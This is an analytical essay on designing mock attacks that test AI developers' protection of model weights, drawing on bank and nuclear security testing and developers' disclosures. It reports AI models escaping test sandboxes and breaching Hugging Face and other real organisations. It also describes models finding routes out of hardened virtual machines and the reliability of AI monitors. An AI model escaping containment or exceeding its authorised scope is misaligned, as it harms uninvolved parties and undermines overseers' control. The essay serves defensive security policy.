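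Someone also has to choose which attacker to imitate. For banks, an outside firm called a threat intelligence provider first studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, which typically takes about four weeks. The firm proposes several attack scenarios, and the bank's test leader picks at least three. At most one may be based on an imagined future threat instead of a known one. That limit might not suit an AI developer, because the public record of attacks on AI companies is short and their most worrying attackers may not have tried yet.

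Separating the people who study the threat from the people who carry out the attack is useful because testers left to themselves may choose the attack they are best at. The two groups can come from the same company, but their staff must work separately. The bank could still choose the three easiest scenarios on the list, which is one reason the supervisor comments on the choice and must approve the intelligence report. Anyone judging such a test should ask to see the scenarios the bank turned down.

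### Choosing the testers

The bank rules require an outside team to have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration and red-team testing, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier jobs. The threat intelligence staff can't help defend the bank at the same time, and the testers can't work for an intelligence firm that does. A comparable rule in 2004 would have kept Wackenhut from carrying out mock attacks on plants it also guarded.

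Under DORA, financial firms may sometimes use their own employees as testers, but must hire outsiders for every third test. With one test every three years, nine years could pass between tests by outsiders. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by adding one consultant to its own team. Significant banks must use outside testers every time.

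An assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows why outside testers matter. In 2023 its red team attacked a large federal agency whose defenders were used to catching the agency's own red team. CISA found that its team, which had different habits, got past nearly all of the defenders' detection methods. This was only one agency, but the problem is likely to be common, since defenders tend to tune their alarms to the attacks they have seen.

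Outside testers still depend on the client for their next job. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the AI evaluation group METR, told Axios that evaluators get access to AI models only because companies volunteer it, so "you have to stay on their good side". He was talking about model evaluators, but a firm hoping for repeat work testing a company's security is in a similar position. In the bank system, a supervisor can block the hiring of unqualified testers, and the testers report every week to both the supervisor and the bank, but an AI developer has no such supervisor unless it invites one.

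The developer probably can't rely on free government help either. CISA is ending six free assessments for operators of critical infrastructure because of its workload (Geller 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*).

### Getting permission

Breaking into somebody's computers without authorisation is a crime, so the testers need written permission from everyone whose property they might attack. The rules of engagement set out which systems and buildings they may attack, how and on what dates, and who can stop the test. If the testers will try to enter an office, they also need a letter to show the guards and the phone number of a manager who will answer at any hour.

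An AI developer often can't authorise every part of a penetration test itself. It may rent its computers from a cloud company, which may rent the building from someone else. The developer can normally authorise an attack on its own accounts and on the software it runs. Only the cloud company can authorise one on the systems that manage the machines for all its customers, and only the building's owner can agree to a break-in through the loading dock. If either refuses, the testers can't attack those systems or enter that way, though a real thief still could.

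At the federal agency, CISA's team used trusted connections to get from the agency's network into those of other federal organisations. According to its advisory, ordinary assessments rarely test such routes because of network ownership, legal agreements and suppliers' secrecy. CISA could test them because the law lets it look for weaknesses in federal systems with or without an agency's permission, a power that hired testers lack.

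The European rules partly address this by letting several financial firms that share a supplier hold a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's own systems. The supplier then has to accommodate one large test instead of many small ones, which may make it more willing to agree.

The rules also forbid testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, deliberately interrupting critical services, adding systems that are out of scope or disclosing the results. Afterwards, testers must remove their tools and securely delete any passwords they collected. Tools left behind can make an organisation easier to attack. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes an assessment in which the agency's team got into a critical infrastructure organisation through a tool left over from an earlier security test.

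### Who knows about it

A small control team inside the bank manages the test. Its members must be senior enough to stop it and know enough to judge the risks. Apart from them, only the bank's top management, the testers, the intelligence firm and the supervisor may know about the test, and they refer to it by a code name where they can. The defenders learn about it only when it is over.

The test has to be kept secret for much longer than at a nuclear site. A bank has up to six months after the supervisor's notice to submit its plan for the scope of the test. With four weeks of intelligence work and the minimum 12 weeks of attack, the control team might have to keep the secret for nearly ten months, compared with about two for a limited-notice test at a Department of Energy site. But a leaked date is less useful to a bank's defenders than to guards, because analysts can't stay on high alert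 through three months of attack the way guards can stand beside a target for an evening.

At Y-12 in 2012, a contractor shared a secret test with the guards who were about to take it. When a bank is tested, its control team must consult the supervisor's test managers before telling any defender about the test. The bank can also lose its attestation, the document certifying that it did a proper test, if secrecy is breached, so the people who know about the test have a reason to keep it secret.

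The control team also has to decide what to do if the defenders notice the intrusion. If they are about to call the police, warn customers or disconnect a system that the business needs, someone who knows about the test must step in first, preferably without revealing more than necessary. That person must also be able to tell within minutes whether an intruder is a tester, because a real attacker could arrive during the same three months.

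### The attempt

The bank rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack. A shorter deadline would force testers to work fast, making them easier to detect than a patient attacker.

Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a piece of information or an account on the internal network. This lets them test the inner defences, which go untested in a force-on-force exercise if the guards stop the attackers at the fence. Testers can also begin with some access, as if they had already tricked or recruited an employee.

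CISA's most recent published assessments, from August 2026, show what this adds. Its red team attacked a water utility and a government organisation at the same time, using similar methods. At the utility, three employees clicked on malicious links, and security staff cut off their machines after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The utility then gave the team access to an internal machine, from which the team took control of the whole network and reached sensitive business systems.

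A news report by Starks (2026), headlined *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, was fair about detection. But a utility that had stopped after the first part could have published an impressive result without learning that its inner defences were weak. The utility caught all three attempts, but by the calculation used earlier for guards, that result is compatible with missing up to 63 percent of such attempts. Even if the utility misses only 10 percent, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through.

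The final report should record all the help the testers received, because reaching the model weights is a much worse result for the company if the testers started with no access than if the company gave them an administrator's account.

### What the defenders noticed, and when

Like guards at a nuclear site, the defenders have to act before the attackers finish, so the test needs a timeline. It should record when the first warning appeared, when a person looked at it, when someone cut off the attackers' access and when the attackers reached the target.

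CISA's older assessments suggest that defenders may not notice the attack at all. In a 2022 test, an organisation with mature defences failed to detect the team even when the team tried to provoke a response, according to CISA (2023). The team that attacked the federal agency in 2023 went undetected by the agency's security centre for five months, although it too had become less careful in the hope of being noticed. It gained full control of the main network and reached the agency's most sensitive servers.

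One afternoon, a bug caused one of the team's tools to send out 8 gigabytes of data, and the agency's systems did not flag the traffic as unusual. That may be the most worrying detail for an AI developer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about 1,000 gigabytes. A thief taking 8 gigabytes a day could copy it in 125 days, which is less time than the team spent undetected.

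The agency's system administrators noticed something odd and looked into it for weeks, but the security centre never heard about it. The agency also kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so a defender who discovered the attack in the fifth month might have had no record of how it began. Managers can fix both problems without knowing anything about hacking.

At the government organisation in the 2026 tests, by contrast, the software did raise alerts, but it rated them as low or medium severity, and analysts already had too many false alarms, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. If analysts can check 200 alerts a day and 300 false ones arrive marked "high", they will never get to the medium ones. Several security centres also used different tools and couldn't see one another's alerts. The red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had spotted it, according to *CISA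 Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). The organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it.

The water utility's alerts were also of medium severity, but its staff acted on them. In *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), WaterISAC, a security group for the water industry, credits the staff's knowledge of normal activity and their authority to act, not the utility's budget. The two organisations may differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation. Still, a developer can easily ask whether the analyst on duty at night may disconnect a machine without waking a manager, and whether that includes a machine in the middle of an expensive training run.

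### Going over it together

After a penetration test of a bank, the attackers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the defenders must write theirs, and both sides must replay the attack step by step. The defenders may remember an alert they dismissed, and the attackers can explain what they were doing at that moment. The two sides also work together on weaknesses they found and on anything the test couldn't cover.

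CISA spent three months on this stage with the federal agency. It withheld the details of its tools so that the defenders would learn to recognise suspicious behaviour instead of a list of known files. The agency later removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts (accounts that programs use to log in) because they were unnecessary.

Once the supervisor has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the underlying cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible and the risk of not fixing it. The bank can receive an attestation that it ran the test properly, even if the attackers reached every flag, but it doesn't get a score. This resembles the NRC's decision to stop rating exercises, except that the bank's supervisor still gets a summary of what the attackers achieved.

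Testers should disclose serious flaws without waiting for the report. CISA's team promptly told the federal agency's trusted agents about the unpatched server it had used to get in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. Meanwhile, someone published code for exploiting the same flaw.

The European regulation's articles on repair don't require a retest, but a company should hold one. In a short, cheap retest, the testers can try the old route and a few close variations. If they fail, the company has decent evidence that it fixed that particular weakness. Waiting for the next full test would take too long. A bank that used all the time allowed would need about 60 weeks to get from the first notice to the repair plan, not counting the supervisor's time for approvals, and an AI developer might replace much of its computing system in that time.

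### What safety limits leave out

Bank tests run on the live systems customers use, so a mistake could crash a service or corrupt data. Testers work under limits to prevent this, but the limits also make the attack less realistic. They can't blackmail an engineer, threaten a family, cause a power cut to distract the defenders, or spend two years getting one of their own people promoted. If testers find no way in, that is only weak evidence that an attacker who ignored these limits would also fail.

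The limits also cut the defenders' response short. If the control team steps in just before the defenders shut down a system, nobody learns whether managers would have accepted the cost of the shutdown. The bank rules allow war games as a last resort when a test can't otherwise continue. Participants can work through such decisions in a war game, but managers find it easier to sacrifice a week of revenue when the loss isn't real.

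### When a test reaches the wrong organisation

Events in July 2026 showed why tests need tight limits. AI developers run mock hacking challenges to measure what their models can do. These test the model, not the company's defences, but they involve real attack skills. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

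Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to a badly controlled test. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The instructions also put no limits on where the models could look for their target. One model carried on after identifying its target as a real system, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic thinks the models probably would have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in and out of scope.

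A human tester would probably have phoned somebody, but companies shouldn't count on that, especially if the testers use AI agents. Before the attack starts, someone should test the boundary by trying to get out of the permitted area. For live systems, which nobody can seal off completely, the testers can set their tools to contact only addresses on an approved list. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker would follow a promising lead anywhere, but an uninvolved company shouldn't have to bear the risk.

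Somebody also needs to watch the test while it runs. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but neither the company nor its partner knew about any of them until a review in late July. The two victims Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed either. Spot checks would not have helped much, because the review found only six test runs out of 141,006 in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one.

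In October 2026, federal agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance urging AI developers to strengthen the isolated environments in which they test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A developer that hires people to attack its systems should want the contract to require the same isolation and to name a person on each side who has checked the boundary and can stop the test at any hour.

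## What AI developers have tested and disclosed

In 2024 *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research institute RAND, advised AI developers to hire outside red teams skilled enough to imitate the attackers they feared. It also described five levels of security, the highest of which might stop the most capable states. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed that outsiders test their systems by attacking them, so they have followed at least part of RAND's advice. But in their main public accounts of these tests, the companies don't say how far the testers got.

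Hiring testers is weak evidence of good security, because badly defended developers hire them too. Suppose that 95 percent of well-defended developers and 90 percent of badly defended ones hire testers and say so. Someone who thinks a developer has a 50 percent chance of being well defended should raise that estimate only to about 51 percent on hearing that it hires testers.

A result would be much more informative. If testers fail to reach the weights at 70 percent of well-defended developers and 20 percent of badly defended ones, a reported failure should raise the estimated probability that the developer is well defended from 50 to about 78 percent. That assumes the developer would also have published a bad result. If it ran three independent tests and published only the best result, the probability should rise only to about 67 percent.

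### Anthropic's tests and its list of threats

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4, describes outside penetration testers and red teamers who regularly look for weaknesses that could expose the model's weights. The company also used red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls, and planned to use outside experts more often. Anthropic did not name the testers or report how long they worked, what access they started with or whether they reached the weights. The company presumably paid them, since they worked through its own testing programme.

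Anthropic described the threats more specifically, listing six parts of a possible attack: compromising employees' devices, suppliers or cloud systems, breaking into offices, turning limited access into wider access, and getting the data out. The standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, and untargeted attacks by states, but not state attacks that singled out Anthropic. This description is detailed enough for testers to plan an attack, but readers can't tell which of the six parts anyone has tested.

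The same report does give a result for a different kind of test, in which people tried to get past the model's safeguards. They found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found ways to fix them. So the company was willing to publish some bad news about its model. It has a good reason to say less about the security of its weights, because details of an unfixed weakness would help a thief. But that reason hardly applies to how many testers there were, how long the test lasted or whether the testers reached their target.

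An appendix to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten security controls for the model weights, such as approval by a second employee and limits on outgoing data, but no tests of them. Anthropic wrote that stopping the most capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders would take more investment than it had yet made.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic gave test results for an AI monitor that watches Claude when it writes code inside the company. The monitor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks in one test, 98 percent of 46 in another and all 37 in a third. It also caught all five attacks that staff had built from real work. Those five were probably the most realistic, but a monitor that missed as many as 45 percent of such attacks could still plausibly catch five out of five. Outsiders can estimate this uncertainty because Anthropic published the numbers, but they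 can't do the same for the security of the weights.

### Who counts as an insider

Whether Anthropic met its own standard depends partly on whom it counts as an insider. Anthropic had committed to protecting its weights against corporate espionage teams, but Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic couldn't keep this commitment in other companies' buildings. If a senior executive at a cloud company ordered a theft, the company's own team could walk up to the machines and alter the access logs. He thought a competent team with that much physical access could copy the weights without much difficulty.

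Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its standard to every cloud deployment and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partners. He later told Habryka that a change to the policy on May 14, 2025 dealt with the objection. The change excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, took the definition to include people at cloud companies.

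Habryka thought almost nobody outside Anthropic would read "insider" that way. He estimated that this reading expanded the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, but Habryka was counting people who could get at the machines, with or without that authorisation.

If each person in the excluded group had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 0.7 percent with 75 people and about 22 percent with 2,500.

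Habryka had the better argument about the wording, because the policy listed "internal employees" as a threat and defined the two kinds of insider in a note to that phrase. Karnofsky's strongest point was that cloud companies were unlikely to steal from their own customers. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that one of the three cloud companies would consider theft worth attempting within a year, which is low but not negligible for something so valuable. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. The February 2026 risk report kept nearly the same definition, which doesn't mention the staff of cloud companies.

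Anthropic had a reason to interpret its standard leniently. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy in force at the time included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic wrote the standard, narrowed it in the month it first applied, and then judged its own compliance. It published the change, which allowed Habryka to argue about it.

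A mock attack could settle part of the dispute. A tester could start with a data-centre technician's access and try to copy a decoy model, if the cloud company agreed. Anthropic requires its partners to run penetration tests, but testing whether outsiders can get into a data centre doesn't show whether its owner could take a customer's files.

### OpenAI's hired attackers

OpenAI has disclosed more about who carries out its mock attacks. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that the security firm SpecterOps was continuously simulating attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. The scope is broad, and naming the firm lets outsiders judge its experience and look for conflicts of interest. But OpenAI gave no results and didn't say whether the model weights were a target.

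SpecterOps was also working with OpenAI to improve the security skills of OpenAI's models. In April 2026 SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined a programme that gives selected organisations access to OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity models. It attributed its selection partly to its experience with large organisations, including OpenAI itself. Nothing suggests that SpecterOps tested OpenAI less rigorously because of these ties, but if the relationship soured, it could now lose this access and the joint work as well as its testing fees.

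OpenAI also raised its maximum bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. The new maximum matches the top of the price range Chris Canal gave for an unpublished flaw, though OpenAI reserves it for exceptional finds.

More recent documents add little about results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists red teaming and penetration testing among the ways the company checks its security controls, but doesn't describe any particular test. On November 2, OpenAI announced that researchers from another outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to challenge the company's defences in an upcoming security sprint.

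Other outside tests examine a developer's models, products or safety mitigations, and are easy to mistake for attempts to break into the company. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that expert red teams were trying to "bypass all of our defenses", meaning its safety mitigations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of its models.

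In November 2026 OpenAI went further and embedded four outside groups in the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups assess whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangement's rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication would be just as useful for a test of whether someone could steal the model weights.

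### Models as testers

OpenAI's most informative results come from using its own models. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint in which more than 250 people used them to look for flaws across over 100 service areas. Participants closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, even though SpecterOps had been running mock attacks on the company's systems since at least March 2025. Some of those issues may have already been known, which would mean that OpenAI had been slow to fix them and that earlier testers had not necessarily missed them.

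A raw count of findings from AI testers means little. OpenAI identified 37 percent of the findings as duplicates and reproduced only 19.5 percent on running software, though some of the rest may have been real flaws that were hard to reproduce. OpenAI also found that some approved fixes had not yet reached all its systems, so a developer that counts a flaw as fixed when an engineer approves the repair may be counting too early.

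A search for flaws doesn't show whether an attacker could have combined them to reach the weights. OpenAI's models could also read the company's code, which an outside attacker normally can't.

In October 2026 OpenAI published something closer to the result of an attack. It had set its strongest models to break out of the isolated systems in which it trains and evaluates new ones. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that confine a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The models started inside these systems, whereas an outside attacker would first have to break in. But an attacker would also have to get the stolen data out, so some of the same barriers could stop both.

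OpenAI strengthened the barriers and resumed training. By November, teams of its models were regularly trying to escape, according to a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

AI testers could solve one of the nuclear inspectors' worst problems, which is having too few trials. If a model attacks a barrier 1,000 times and always fails, its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and a model that can't detect a certain kind of flaw will probably miss it all 1,000 times.

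That problem gets worse if the same models also build and guard the system. OpenAI uses its models to check code before release, according to *The Defender's Window* by its president, Greg Brockman. AI systems also check nearly all its security alerts first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. A shared blind spot could let a flaw into the code, hide it from the testers and keep the resulting alert from reaching a person. Cathedral's researchers may notice things that OpenAI's staff miss, but they will be using OpenAI's models too.

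### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend how well the company should protect the weights of its more dangerous models. Testers can use these recommendations as a standard, but only an attack could show whether the company meets them.

The best-known outside judgement of Microsoft's security followed a real attack. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the company's security culture inadequate after examining how hackers linked to China had read officials' email in 2023. The board made this judgement before Microsoft began hosting Claude, so it is only modest evidence about the company's security now.

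The journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an xAI employee had left a key to the company's private models on the code-sharing site GitHub. The security firm GitGuardian found the key by scanning public code and warned the employee, but the key still worked about two months later. No mock attack was needed to find it, and a better process for handling such warnings would have fixed the problem.

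### What the law requires

The NRC has to hold force-on-force exercises by law. AI developers face weaker duties.

| Rule | Must anyone attack the company? | Must outsiders do it? | Must the company publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Red-teaming is a listed measure, but companies may use alternatives | Outside security reviews are listed too, with the same flexibility | No |
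| California's SB 53 | No | No | No, only its framework for managing risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No, only its framework for managing risk |
| US federal law | No general requirement | No | No |

Developers can sign the EU code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code comes closest to requiring a break-in test, but the information developers provide under it goes mainly to officials. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of a fuller document it keeps under the code, so European officials may be able to see test results that customers can't.

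California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights and use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could comply by accurately describing a weak testing programme. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to SB 53.

The rules also differ on what a company must report after a theft. The EU code requires developers to tell officials about a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. SB 53, as enacted, includes theft of weights in its definition of a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury.

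The October 2026 guidance from federal agencies on isolating models is voluntary. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules and, until it does, supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Such bills could make qualified outside assessors easier to find, but an independent assessment of a model can leave out the company's own defences.

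### Assurances and breaches

In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it ran its models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. Two months later, its models escaped from the hacking test described earlier and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. The weaknesses they used included previously unknown vulnerabilities and login credentials that had leaked online, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but a human attacker could also have used leaked credentials.

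OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes stronger controls designed so that a single compromised task or supporting service wouldn't be enough to give unauthorised internet access. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access anyway. Monitors detected it, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

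Both assurances may have accurately described how OpenAI designed its systems, but a description of the design can't reveal a configuration error. Such an error, like a missing rifle at Turkey Point, is a difference between the design and what is in place on a given day.

In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents allegedly escaped from testing environments, according to EconoTimes. If that figure is roughly right, the two escapes OpenAI described in detail are a poor guide to how often escapes happen.

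Suppliers can also leak data. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an attacker had taken some users' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. Even a thorough mock attack on OpenAI's own corporate, cloud and production systems might not have tested Mixpanel's defences. None of these incidents was a known theft of model weights.

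### What outside reviewers found

After the July breach, safety experts suggested that OpenAI might have crossed one of its own red lines, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). If a model could carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, OpenAI's voluntary policy was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

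On August 7, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level of capability. Later that month, it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI itself judged whether this response was enough.

Outsiders have looked more closely at Anthropic. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities. Some have since been fixed. The full report isn't public.

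## Designing a test that resists the same failures

An AI developer can easily avoid some of the weaknesses of nuclear force-on-force exercises. Its defenders don't carry guns, so nobody has to warn them about a test. The testers can attack the systems the company really uses, without needing lasers to simulate gunfire or referees to judge the results. Logs record much of what happens, and the testers can repeat a small trial the following week. But the most capable attackers are foreign intelligence services, and no contractor has their resources.

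| Nuclear weakness | Does a developer's test share it? | Control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers tied to the defenders | Yes, since the developer picks and pays the testers | An outside body assigns and pays them | Fees and a new institution |
| Leaked scenarios | Much less, since few people need to know | A small control team that keeps the plan off company systems | Someone on call at all hours |
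| Special readiness | Only if the defenders expect the test | Trials at random times | Interruptions for staff |
| Limited threat | Yes, and it is worse | A head start for the testers; government attackers | Secrecy and new security risks |
| Few trials | Only for long campaigns | Dozens of small trials with a decoy | Testers' and defenders' time |
| Results without consequences | Yes | Consequences fixed before the test | Possible delays to new models |
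| Secrecy about outcomes | Yes | A promise to publish the main facts after repairs | Embarrassment, and a little help to attackers |

### Who picks and pays the testers

A firm that tests an AI developer's security doesn't usually guard the developer as well, so its conflict of interest is milder than Wackenhut's, but it still wants to be hired again. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that auditors who compete for their clients' fees may end up "rubber stamping". They list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy and large customers as other possible sources of funding. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works.

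They think insurers deserve particular attention, since an insurer makes money by judging risks accurately. But an insurer has this incentive only for losses its policy covers. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that an attack on their systems could do. If thieves used a stolen model to attack a hospital abroad, the developer's insurer might owe nothing, so it would have little reason to pay for a test against those thieves.

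A levy would avoid this problem unless the companies that pay it choose the testers, as the nuclear industry did in 2004. The managers of the testing fund should assign the testers, and a developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a team after a bad result.

A shortage of skilled testers is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Ordinary penetration testing is a mature business, but far fewer firms know how to test protections for model weights. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a more thorough one $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year. These audits cover much more than mock break-ins. Even the highest figure is small for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

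Until such a fund exists, a developer can hire a firm on terms that cost almost nothing extra: a three-year contract, the same pay whatever the firm finds, and an agreement that either side will announce an early end to the contract.

### Surprise on a live system

If each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking the plan, as assumed earlier, a control team of five would leak it about 10 percent of the time. The team should also keep the plan off the company's systems. If the AI models that check security alerts can also read shared documents, the plan could reach the defence even if nobody on the team reveals it.

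Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they called the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could create the same problem by accident if its staff tuned their alarms to the testers' tools. Testers should therefore change their tools, accounts and addresses between trials.

Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only in the highest of their four audit levels, which they thought might become feasible in late 2027. A surprise attempt to send out a decoy file needs none of the new hardware or cryptography that makes this level so difficult.

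In a surprise test, defenders may disconnect a service that customers need, or spend a weekend chasing a tester. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should find out how tighter security affects their staff, because proposals that ignore those effects tend not to be adopted. A company can reasonably tell everyone in January that tests will happen during the year, as long as it doesn't say when.

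Copying a file leaves no gap in an inventory, so defenders have to detect the theft from logs. A test can check whether they do, because the testers know exactly what they took. Before seeing the testers' notes, the defenders should list everything they think left the network. If the testers took three files and the defenders list only two, the company has found a kind of theft that its defenders can miss.

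The developer's systems also change much faster than a nuclear plant. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding. For instance, testers could state in their report that a pass assumes all outgoing traffic goes through one gateway. If an engineer then opened a second gateway, the pass would lapse until the testers had tried it. Somebody has to keep checking that the assumptions hold, though software can do much of this.

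### Suppliers who say no

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but a test limited to the developer's own network would leave out this kind of route.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. A test report could similarly list every supplier that refused access and treat each one as a possible way in for an attacker.

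Sometimes a supplier has a good reason to refuse a test. A cloud company can't let outside testers attack the machines that manage all its customers' data, but it could build a separate copy of that system for them to attack. This would cost money and give weaker evidence, since the copy might lack a flaw in the original. A developer should ask for permission to test before it signs the contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

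### Government attackers

Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report on model weights, proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The agencies would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' passwords, including techniques that commercial testers can't replicate. Developers would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. This proposal most directly addresses the problem of testing against a limited threat.

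The current US programme tests AI models rather than their developers' security. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary system with classified benchmarks run by the NSA, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The tests measure whether a model can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), so a developer could take part without learning whether a thief could break into its own systems. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. In Europe, the code of practice requires developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, but this is also for testing models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

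Other proposals are more modest. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, suggest that the NSA help developers detect threats on a voluntary basis and that the government accredit outside auditors. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers support. He is probably right about speed, but the existing channels are mostly for sharing information about threats and models, and they don't include mock attacks.

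Secrecy is a serious objection to government testers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the model tests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the agency's dealings with developers to "a secret regulatory regime". A classified exercise could help a company fix its defences without its customers learning anything about the result. Companies, however, worry that information they volunteer to agencies could become public, and Meserole asked for clearer rules on when that could happen. As a compromise, the agencies could publish each year how many developers they attacked and how often they reached the target.

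Government testers also bring new risks. A team that has broken in once knows how to do it again, and its notes would be valuable to a spy. Using an undisclosed flaw on a live network could reveal it to others. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret for its own use. Quarterly exercises at six developers would mean 24 operations a year for people who already have other work.

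Giving the testers a head start, such as an employee's password, is a cheaper substitute for some of this. If a state's hackers have a 95 percent chance of getting into the network and then a 40 percent chance of getting the weights out, they succeed 38 percent of the time. Lowering their chance of getting in to 80 percent would reduce that only to 32 percent, while lowering their chance of getting the weights out to 10 percent would reduce it to 9.5 percent. A commercial team that starts with the password can test how hard it is to get the weights out, which matters more in this example.

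Such a team still lacks an intelligence service's patience and secret techniques. Government-run exercises would therefore be worthwhile, perhaps once a year, at developers whose models would be especially dangerous if a hostile state obtained them.

### Consequences and publicity

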